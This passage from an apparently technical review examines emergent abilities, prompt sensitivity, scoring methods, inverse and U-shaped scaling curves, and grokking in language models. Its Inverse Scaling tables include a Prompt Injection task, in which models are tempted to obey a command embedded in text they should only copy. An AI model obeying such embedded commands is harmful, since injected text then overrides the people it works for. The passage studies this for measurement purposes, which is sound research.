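Berti and colleagues point out that in-context learning can improve gradually, whereas they read Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence as centered on sudden gains. If in-context learning improves steadily and each task needs a certain amount of it, a forecaster could in principle measure it in small models and predict when a task will become solvable. Lu and colleagues' claim about predictability depends on someone succeeding at this. Even if in-context learning explains an ability, small models still lack that ability, so it can still be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense.

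A model can also lose its in-context learning ability without losing knowledge. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady's team continued training a model but switched abruptly to text in another language. In-context learning collapsed almost entirely within 2,000 steps, which held back the model's later abilities even though it was learning the new language. On a plot of scores against training steps, this could look like a loss of knowledge.

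### How much scores vary between prompts

Two large studies found that model scores can depend heavily on how a prompt is formatted or worded. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts with examples. Accuracy for LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions across 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. The wording changed both the models' scores and their rankings.

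The largest gaps between prompts are extreme cases, but they can be bigger than the jumps analysts are trying to explain. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 55% with the best prompt and 9% with the worst. A curve could show either score for this model, depending on the prompt used.

Using the same prompt for every model doesn't solve the problem. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works for one model only weakly predicts how well it works for another. If the choice of prompt shifts each model's score independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two neighbouring models' scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Averaging each model's score over 12 prompts reduces this to about 4.

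The evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt changes is mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 11 classification tasks in which larger models were less sensitive, while *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites another study, ProSA, in which they were not uniformly less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open models, and its results suggested that several factors affect sensitivity.

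Some of the disagreement may come from which part of the prompt was edited. In two model families, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the prompt and larger models to changes in the first half. The paper used a theoretical bound on sensitivity, so it is unclear how much these changes affect accuracy. Still, an analyst who varied only the final instruction might wrongly conclude that sensitivity falls with size.

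### Whether answer-reading rules inflated the effect

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the method of scoring the answers. The researchers gave seven models 12 prompts on each of six benchmarks and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method compared the probabilities of the options or looked for the answer with fixed rules. The other used a second language model to judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

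On ARC-Challenge, the traditional accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 under the judge. The next table shows how consistently the prompts ranked the models, where 1 means that every prompt gave the same order. The last column gives the share of questions that one model got right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12, based on human markers' checks of its answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

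| Benchmark | Rank agreement, traditional | Rank agreement, judge | Same result under all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows cover the same four open models under both methods. On MATH, the traditional rules already recognized equivalent expressions and were about as stable as the judge, which supports Hua and colleagues' explanation.

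However, the last column shows that prompts changed many individual answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the model's result depended on the prompt for almost half the questions. The average can still stay steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. A steady average helps when plotting a capability curve, but the prompt still matters to an analyst who wants to know which questions a model can answer.

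The multiple-choice comparison also changes two things at once. The traditional method uses the model's probabilities, while the judge grades a written answer. The two methods can give recent models very different scores. On one cybersecurity test, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that Gemma-4 led Qwen3.6 by 27 points when scored by probability (86.6% to 59.2%) but trailed it by 40 when scored on written answers (45.7% to 85.9%).

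Hua and colleagues' results give good reason to distrust the most extreme figures for capable, instruction-tuned models. They don't show whether the same holds for capability curves, because the study's four open models were all about the same size. The study also included no small models without instruction tuning, which are the most likely to answer in the wrong format.

A judge has its own prompt, and rewording that prompt can change the marks. Making the judge follow a stricter output format may not fix this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) at first found that judges agreed more under stricter prompts, but the effect practically disappeared in a set of prompts written to test it. The analyst should therefore mark a sample by hand, as Hua and colleagues did, and include small models in the sample.

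### Testing a model family with several prompts

1. Before looking at any scores, the analyst writes about a dozen prompts. They should vary the wording at the beginning and the end, the labels on the options and the number of examples. For multiple choice, half can use letters and half cloze.
2. Every model answers the same questions with every prompt, under the same limit on response length.
3. The analyst saves the full responses and sorts invalid ones by cause: no answer, an answer in the wrong place, a refusal or a response that ran out of space.
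4. For each model and prompt, the analyst calculates measured accuracy, the share of valid answers, and accuracy among valid answers.
5. The main plot shows each model's median score and the range across prompts. A second plot below it shows the share of valid answers on the same horizontal axis.
6. If the share of valid answers rises where the score jumps, the analyst rescores the saved responses with a looser rule and checks whether the jump shrinks.

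The plot should also show the individual prompts as faint points, because the median can jump when results change on only a few prompts. Suppose a model scores 5% with prompts it can't follow and 50% with prompts it can. If one model follows five of 12 prompts and the next follows seven, the median rises from 5% to 50%, but the average rises only from 24% to 31%.

Choosing the best prompt separately for each model can also create a jump. If a model's scores across prompts follow a bell curve, the best of 12 prompts scores on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation might be 2 points for a small model scoring near zero and 12 points for a larger model. Choosing the best prompt would then add about 3 points to the small model's score and 20 to the larger model's.

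Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models by their scores on their best prompts when choosing one to build a product on, since the developer will tune the prompt. To measure robustness, they recommend averaging scores over many prompts. An analyst who wants a best-prompt curve should test every model on the same candidate prompts, pick each model's best prompt using half of the questions, and report its score on the other half.

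Prompts can also turn a falling curve into a U-shaped one, and the software around a commercial model can shift its score in similar ways. Later sections cover both cases.

### Fine-tuning as a check for hidden ability

If a model fails with every prompt, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but need more than a prompt to use it. Fine-tuning can help to tell these cases apart. The forecasting method mentioned earlier, developed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), uses fine-tuning to make an ability appear in smaller models.

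They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar. They described each curve with a flat line that bends upwards when loss falls below a threshold E:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score on the flat part and A is the slope after the bend. Fine-tuned models showed the same kind of bend, but at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues summarized the shift as

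E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. The forecast works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune checkpoints that still score near chance on different amounts of data.
2. They fit both formulas to the results together.
3. They set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

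Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted the threshold to within 0.1 in loss on all four tests. This is a loose tolerance, because an error of 0.1 can nearly double the predicted model size, as an earlier section showed. When they left out the more advanced checkpoints, the method still worked with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tests. A developer planning a model with ten times the compute would need an earlier prediction than this.

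They also applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the three Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. No one can check this, because Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that a model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one. If fine-tuning only taught the answer format, data beyond a few hundred examples should make little difference. The threshold kept moving as they added data, which suggests that the models also learned something about the task. Some of the gain can also be trivial, since always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

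Fine-tuning can also make comparisons between models fairer. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles popular tests, so newer models may be better prepared for them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) corrected for this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. Older and newer models then followed the same trend on MMLU, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. Reported jumps largely disappeared, including some that the scoring rule couldn't explain.

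Snell and colleagues still saw a bend after fine-tuning, but it came earlier. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning moves the bend below the smallest models on the plot. Testing smaller models would show whether this happened.

To separate the effect of format from that of knowledge, the analyst can fine-tune two copies of each model, one on questions from the test's subject and the other on the same number of questions in the same format from an unrelated subject. If both copies improve equally, the models mainly needed to learn the format. If only the first improves, the models needed practice with the subject, and misunderstanding the prompt does not fully explain the original failure.

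## U-shaped and inverse curves

Awkward prompts and formats mostly lower the scores of small models. On some tasks, though, scores fall as models grow, and sometimes recover at even larger sizes.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered a $250,000 prize pool for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to show falling scores on GPT-3 models. *Inverse Scaling* reports that the organisers then tried the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder to win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. Because a task with wrong answers in its key would also show inverse scaling, they paid people to answer a sample of the questions, and these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Eleven of the 99 entries won a third prize, but none won a higher one, partly because entrants had not shown convincingly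 that the failures would matter in practice.

In Memo Trap, a winning task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the model has to continue this text: "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow". The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models have memorized the proverb better, so they more often assign the higher probability to "fonder", which is wrong here.

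Another task, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions. One prompt introduces a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, then gives "A beagle is not a type of _____?" with the options A (dog) and B (pigeon). The correct answer is B. Small models choose roughly at random, while larger ones tend to choose A.

| Task | What the model should do | Tempting mistake | Proposed cause |
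|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains an error | Correct the error | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a new word | Give the usual ending | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Use the usual meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Reject it, as people often do | Unwanted imitation |
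| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it | Distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer a negated question | Ignore the "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to two significant figures | Round to two decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds information | Pick the fact that repeats the text | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
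| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the last example's answer | Misleading examples |

A strong prior means that what the model learned in training outweighs the instructions in the prompt. Unwanted imitation means that the model repeats human mistakes from its training text. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. Misleading examples have correct answers but also fit a wrong rule. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt first gives ten bets, where the good ones win and the bad ones lose. The question that follows is about a man who accepted a 94% chance of losing $50 for a 6% chance of gaining $5, and happened to win. He should have refused, since the bet loses $46.70 on average, but the ten examples also fit the rule that a winning bet was a good one.

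These causes are hypotheses, and they overlap. Memo Trap, for example, could equally well count as a distractor task.

### Four sizes of PaLM

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* ran the same prompts on Google's PaLM models. The largest was trained with more than four times the compute of any model in the contest. Scores are percentages, except for Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss, where lower is better.

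| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
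| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |

Performance turned upwards on six tasks, but the largest model outperformed the smallest on only two of them, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On NeQA, the largest model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

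With so few sizes, each U also depends on a single model at one end. On NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs, only the 540-billion-parameter model shows the recovery. On Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, the fall depends on the 1-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the rest. Without that model, these three curves only rise, and the fall on Memo Trap shrinks to 2.5 points, which could be chance on its 936 questions. Other model families do support the fall on Hindsight Neglect, since all of those in the contest started near chance and dropped below it at around 10²² operations.

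The labels are also imprecise. The paper counts Prompt Injection as inverse, although loss on the task improved at the largest model size. Each curve has only four points, so one wrong score can change its shape. An early version of the paper undercounted the U-shaped tasks because an author had accidentally swapped two of the 62-billion-parameter scores.

The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always agrees scores 100% and one that always disagrees scores 0%. The swing from 100% to 0% and back to 76% may reflect a changing preference between "Yes" and "No", with no change in logical ability. Adding invalid arguments, for which the answer is "No", would show whether logical ability changed.

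### Adding an example or written-out reasoning

A worked example in the prompt changed several of these shapes. When each question came with a different example drawn at random from the same task, all four inverse curves became U-shaped or flat. The paper also tried one fixed example for every question, with and without written-out reasoning. These are the largest model's scores:

| Task | No example | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with reasoning |
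|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 40.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Memo Trap | 40.2 | 57.8 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Into the Unknown | 36.7 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Redefine | 44.1 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Sig Figs | 59.9 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 32.5 |

On Pattern Match Suppression, random examples raised the score to 24.4%, while the fixed example left it at 0.2% and the curve remained inverse.

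Reasoning helped the largest model most on NeQA, Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression, but more than halved its score on Sig Figs. It also turned several U-shaped curves into rising ones, partly because the scoring changed. For the other prompts, the software compared the probabilities of the given answers. With reasoning, the model had to write its answer, and the software accepted only an exact match. The 1-billion-parameter model's score on Resisting Correction then fell from 96.1% to 0.8%. The paper attributes the rising curve on Redefine to small models doing worse than before.

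The contest organisers tried up to 72 examples per prompt on other model families. The trend improved on four tasks, including Modus Tollens and Pattern Match Suppression. On Sig Figs, extra examples made every model they tested perform worse. Anyone reporting an inverse curve should therefore specify the prompt that produced it.

### Distractor tasks and what they predict

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* suggests that scores fall and then recover because each problem contains a true task and a distractor task. Small models can do neither. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, which gives the wrong answer, and large models can ignore it and do the true task. The paper calls this hypothesis speculative and does not test it.

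Suppose each question has two options and the distractor always leads to the wrong one. If a model solves a share s of the questions, follows the distractor on a share d and guesses the rest, then

score = s + (1 − s − d) / 2

| Model | Solves | Follows the distractor | Guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 0% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Large | 70% | 20% | 10% | 75% |

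The medium model has learned more than the small one, including that beagles are dogs, but it hasn't yet learned to take account of "not".

The score alone can't confirm this, because different mixtures give the same result. A model that solves 10% of the questions and is distracted on 70% also scores 20%. Adding a third option that neither task favours, such as "Absence makes the heart grow purple", would help distinguish these mixtures. If guesses spread evenly, the medium model would pick the tempting option 73% of the time and each of the others 13%. Subtracting the neutral option's share from the tempting option's share gives the 60% distraction rate.

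For NeQA, an analyst can also remove the "not" and ask each question again. A model that ignores the word will give the same answer both times. The paper points out that measuring the distractor task on its own is an imperfect test, because skill at one task can also help with the other. For example, a model needs to know what a beagle is to answer a question about what a beagle is not.

The bigger weakness is that the hypothesis fits almost any curve. The paper names a possible distractor for all eleven tasks, including the four it labels inverse and the one where performance never fell. Without a way to measure how strongly a distractor attracts a model, nobody can use the hypothesis to predict which curves will change direction, or at what model size.

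*Inverse Scaling* describes an eventual recovery in performance at larger sizes as plausible for distractor tasks and misleading examples, since a capable enough model should work out the real task. Recovery is harder to predict where the cause is strong priors or imitation. GPT-4's results from 2023 fit this only partly. The model was nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra and below chance on Memo Trap, as expected, but it was also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, the one winning task where the paper attributes inverse scaling to imitation. The paper predicts that performance on Prompt Injection will keep getting worse with size unless developers train models to distinguish instructions from other text.

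### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat curve can hide a U-shape if different questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in six multiple-choice tasks on which accuracy stays flat and then jumps. They tested 56 open models and scored each answer as

−(correct option's share of the probability − 1)²

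so that zero is perfect. They then sorted the questions by difficulty and plotted each group separately. On the hardest questions, scores fell with compute and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell, and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until the easy questions began their second rise, and at about that point the overall score took off.

Some hard questions may contain distractors. One asks where heat "doesn't" flow, and small models gave the right answer an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% both to the answer that would be right without the negation and to an option that is wrong either way, so this question is weak evidence that they ignored the negation.

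Wu and Lo's method of sorting the questions is a larger concern. They defined a question's difficulty as its average score across all the models below the jump, and then plotted those same models. This can create mirrored curves even if no model has any ability to answer the questions. In the invented example below, five models answer two-option questions. Model 1 favours neither option. Models 2, 3 and 4 share a habit, such as favouring the longer option, that happens to give the right answer on half of the questions. Model 5 has an unrelated habit. The numbers are average probabilities for the correct option, in per cent.

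| Questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted as easy | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Sorted as hard | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The "easy" questions form an inverted U and the "hard" ones a U because the questions were sorted by the models' own answers, which put those that the middle models' habit got right in the "easy" group. Wu and Lo's curves may also have other causes. Sorting the questions by how often people get them right would be a better test, since the groups would not depend on the models' answers.

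Wu and Lo compare the easy curve to double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. In the usual account, the error rises when a model is large enough to fit the noise in its training data. Much larger models can fit the same data in many ways and can end up with one that works better on new examples. It is doubtful that language models pass through the same stage, even though the shapes match, because they are usually trained on most of their text only once and their overall loss falls steadily with size.

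### Does the grouping forecast a jump?

Wu and Lo also turned the pattern into a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Split the questions into easy, medium and hard, using only models below the jump.
2. Fit a parabola to the hard group's scores and a more flexible curve, a fifth-degree polynomial, to the easy group's.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models.

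On MMLU, this forecast captured the coming rise, which a sigmoid missed. On an arithmetic task, the sigmoid's forecast looked decent but did not predict the acceleration.

These successes are less impressive than they look, because Wu and Lo located the jump by eye on the complete curve and then fitted the models just below it, which a forecaster who doesn't yet have the larger models can't do.

The parabola also makes the forecast recover after a slowing decline. If hard questions score 50, 40 and 36 on three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, the parabola through these points continues with 38, 46, 60, 80 and 106. The forecast would be the same if the real scores were about to level off at 35. Wu and Lo already knew that scores would jump on all three tasks in the forecasting test. Trying the method on tasks where scores stayed flat would show how often it predicts a jump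 that doesn't happen.

### Falls during training

Scores can also fall during a single model's training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested the eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, from 4 billion to 300 billion training tokens. They used the ten Inverse Scaling Prize tasks scored by accuracy and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses facts over popular misconceptions.

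Accuracy clearly declined over training on Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and both versions of TruthfulQA. On all five, it declined faster in larger models. On Redefine, Repetitive Algebra and Resisting Correction, only the largest one or two models showed signs of a decline.

A regression can miss a late drop in accuracy, as happened on the Resisting Correction task. Michaelov and Bergen fitted a regression to all 64 scores on each task, and on this one it showed accuracy rising with both model size and training. But the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training. The regression's p-values are also probably too small, because eight checkpoints from one run are not independent.

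The Anthropic models in the Inverse Scaling Prize gave similar results over the same range of sizes. The organisers tested 15 checkpoints of each size and found that trends could reverse more than once. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, jumped at about a billion tokens, and then rose and fell again near the end, so the shape of the curve would depend on the last checkpoint tested.

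Both studies chose tasks on which larger models were already known or suspected to do worse. They show that accuracy on a task can fall while models improve in general, but not how common this is.

### How to test for a U

The usual test for a U-shape is to fit a parabola and check whether its bend is statistically significant. This test often finds turns that don't exist. For example, suppose six models score 30, 55, 65, 69, 70 and 71. The scores never fall, but the best-fitting parabola peaks near the fifth model, then drops from 73 at the fifth to 69 at the sixth. Its bend is still significant (p ≈ 0.02).

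A parabola that curves sharply enough to follow the steep early rise can't then stay level, so it turns down. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, simulated many relationships of this kind and found that, in realistic cases, fitting a parabola can produce a false U every time. His 2018 journal article, *Two Lines*, gives the example of y = log(x), which never stops rising. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a recent case, a survey-based claim that workers are most creative when they use AI moderately. The apparent decline among heavy users came from a steep rise among light users, and it vanished when Simonsohn excluded the light users.

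His alternative, the two-lines test, works as follows:

1. Choose a break point and fit one straight line to the scores below it and another to the scores above it. The lines don't have to meet.
2. Conclude that there is a U only if the slopes have opposite signs and each differs significantly from zero.
3. Set the break with a procedure that Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood", which moves it so as to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one.
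4. Use robust standard errors, which allow the noise to differ along the curve. Without them, one example gave false positives about 20% of the time.

Each line estimates only the average slope on its side. That is enough to test for a change of direction, even if neither line describes the true curve.

Most model families have too few sizes for this test. Two lines have four constants, so they fit PaLM's four scores perfectly and the noise can't be estimated. With three models on each side, a slope must be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 2.4 for five on each side. Robust standard errors are also unreliable with so few points, so even ten sizes is a modest number.

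With fewer sizes, an analyst can adapt the simulation described earlier for jumps. The analyst starts from the curve that fits the scores most closely without ever rising, then simulates how often noise alone would produce a recovery as large as the observed one. Some such check is essential because chance alone often puts the lowest score in the middle. If five models are equally able, one of the middle three will have the lowest score 60% of the time.

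It is worth repeating training runs at the turning point and both ends of the curve, because a U-shaped average across runs can come from changes in the share of runs that succeed.

### Small models that beat large ones on 115 problems

Selecting a subset of problems can produce an inverse curve, as a recent claim shows. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim argues that large models reach wrong answers on these problems because they write too much, and that asking for short answers fixes this.

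He chose the 115 problems on which the small models' average accuracy was more than five points above the large models', then used the same answers to measure the gap. This selection rule guarantees that all 115 gaps favour small models, though he presents that result as a sign of a systematic effect. His significance tests have the same flaw.

Chance alone could produce many such problems. The text mentions ten small and eleven large models, but the paper's list of models has 19 small and four large. If each small model had a 70% chance of solving a problem, each large model had an 85% chance, and the outcomes were independent, the small models would lead by more than five points on about 15% of problems, and by an average of 20 points on those. This is only a rough comparison, because real models tend to fail on the same problems, and some problems are too easy or too hard to separate them.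 The observed lead of 28.4 points is larger and may include a real effect, but the number of problems is not evidence of one.

The experiment with short answers appears stronger because Hakim deliberately changed the prompt. Hakim gave seven models the 115 problems again. With the original prompt, the four larger models got 40.2% right and the three smaller ones got 84.4%. When the prompt asked for brief answers, the larger models' accuracy rose to 66.5% and the smaller models' accuracy fell to 81.3%.

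Any new prompt should produce some of that change. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the original prompt would largely reproduce the answers used to select these problems, including errors the large models made by chance. A new prompt produces new answers, which should include fewer of these chance errors. Rewording the original prompt without asking for brevity would show how much of the gain comes from changing the wording alone.

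The brief prompt also differed in more than length. On multiple-choice problems, it told the model to answer with a letter, while the original gave only the question and the word "Answer:". The software marked a response as wrong if it could not find a clear letter. The gap shrank most on easy science questions, from 71.4 points to 18.8, and large models seem unlikely to have lost the ability to answer them. On BoolQ, where both prompts asked for "Yes" or "No", the gap didn't shrink.

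Large models overtook small ones on two benchmarks, but Hakim used only 13 selected problems from one and 11 from the other. Two of his four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below his cut-off for large models. He acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they showed the effect strongly, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

A fairer test would select problems using half of the models in each size group and measure the gap on the other half. It would then run the original prompt, a neutral rewording and the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems, with the same instruction about letters in each prompt. If brevity helps large models more than small ones, the difference should also appear on problems that were not selected to show it.

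## Abrupt changes during training and how to confirm them

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing separate models. Checkpoints from one training run give a closer view because they share an architecture, starting weights and a source of training text. If a score jumps between two checkpoints, an analyst can inspect both for the part of the model that changed.

### Reading a single run

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can tell when a change happened and how long it took. After the first thousand steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. A score that is low at step 40,000 and high at step 41,000 may have risen within ten steps or climbed steadily over the whole thousand.

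The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis matters for training steps as it does for model size. The table shows how wide two changes appear on a ten-centimetre axis running from step 1 to step 143,000, the end of a Pythia run.

| Change | Linear axis (cm) | Logarithmic axis (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| From step 1,000 to 4,000 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| From step 100,000 to 140,000 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

A linear axis of training steps can make an early change look abrupt, and a logarithmic axis can do the same to a late change, so it is safest to plot the results on both and report how many steps the change took.

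To find when an ability appears, Baherwani and colleagues test the last checkpoint and then run a binary search, which takes about eight tests instead of one for each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. They place the change midway between the last failure and the first success. In the example above, this would be step 40,500, which could be wrong by up to 500 steps, so an analyst should report both checkpoints. The search assumes that a model never loses an ability once it has gained it. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks, but the assumption would fail on a task like Resisting Correction, where accuracy changed direction several times during training.

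To look more closely, a developer can restart the run from the last checkpoint before the change, with the same data in the same order, and save a checkpoint every ten steps. Outsiders can't do this with Pythia, because its original training text is no longer available. If a jump coincides with a drop in the learning rate, the checks in the earlier section on checkpoints should come first.

### Grokking

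The best-understood abrupt change occurs in very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested on the rest. It got nearly all of the training half right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1 million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

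On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 1 million, a rise between step 100,000 and step 1 million takes up only a sixth of the width, but it could have lasted for nine-tenths of the training.

The delay grows as the training set shrinks. On another table, when the training share was around 25 to 30%, reducing it by one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. Reducing it by five points would therefore multiply the delay by five to eight. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out parts of the table tended to rise together.

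Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all additions modulo 113. The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It scores every possible answer c to a + b with a sum of waves:

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

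where the αₖ are weights. Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct. One wave alone would hardly separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. But the same answer gets −0.990 for k = 35, and with equal weights the five waves give it a total of 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues then took two measurements at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only these five frequencies in the network's output, so it measures how well the wave mechanism works by itself. Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and tests the network on its training examples, which shows how much the network still relies on memorized answers.

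| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorizes the examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | The wave mechanism forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorized answers disappear |

Training and test loss both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the mechanism grew. Test loss is already continuous, so replacing accuracy with a continuous score would not have revealed this growth.

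The network also depends on the mechanism. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in its internal activity that carry the five waves, loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those ten directions, loss fell by half.

However, they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they could not predict when the jump would happen. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

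Training conditions can determine whether grokking occurs. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked on this task without weight decay or another form of regularization. Power and colleagues' division example showed grokking without weight decay, so weight decay isn't essential in every setup. They found that noise from training on small batches also helps networks generalize. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one way to control grokking is to change the size of the weights at the start of training. The review also describes a theory in which a memorizing mechanism competes with a more efficient general one. That theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize loses the ability.

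Grokking is a late improvement on new examples after training loss has already become very low. A sudden jump during ordinary language-model training is usually not grokking, because the training loss is still falling. Baherwani and colleagues therefore use the term "abrupt learning" for sudden drops in training loss itself. Plotting training loss and test loss on the same task shows whether a jump is grokking or abrupt learning.

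### Induction heads and syntax

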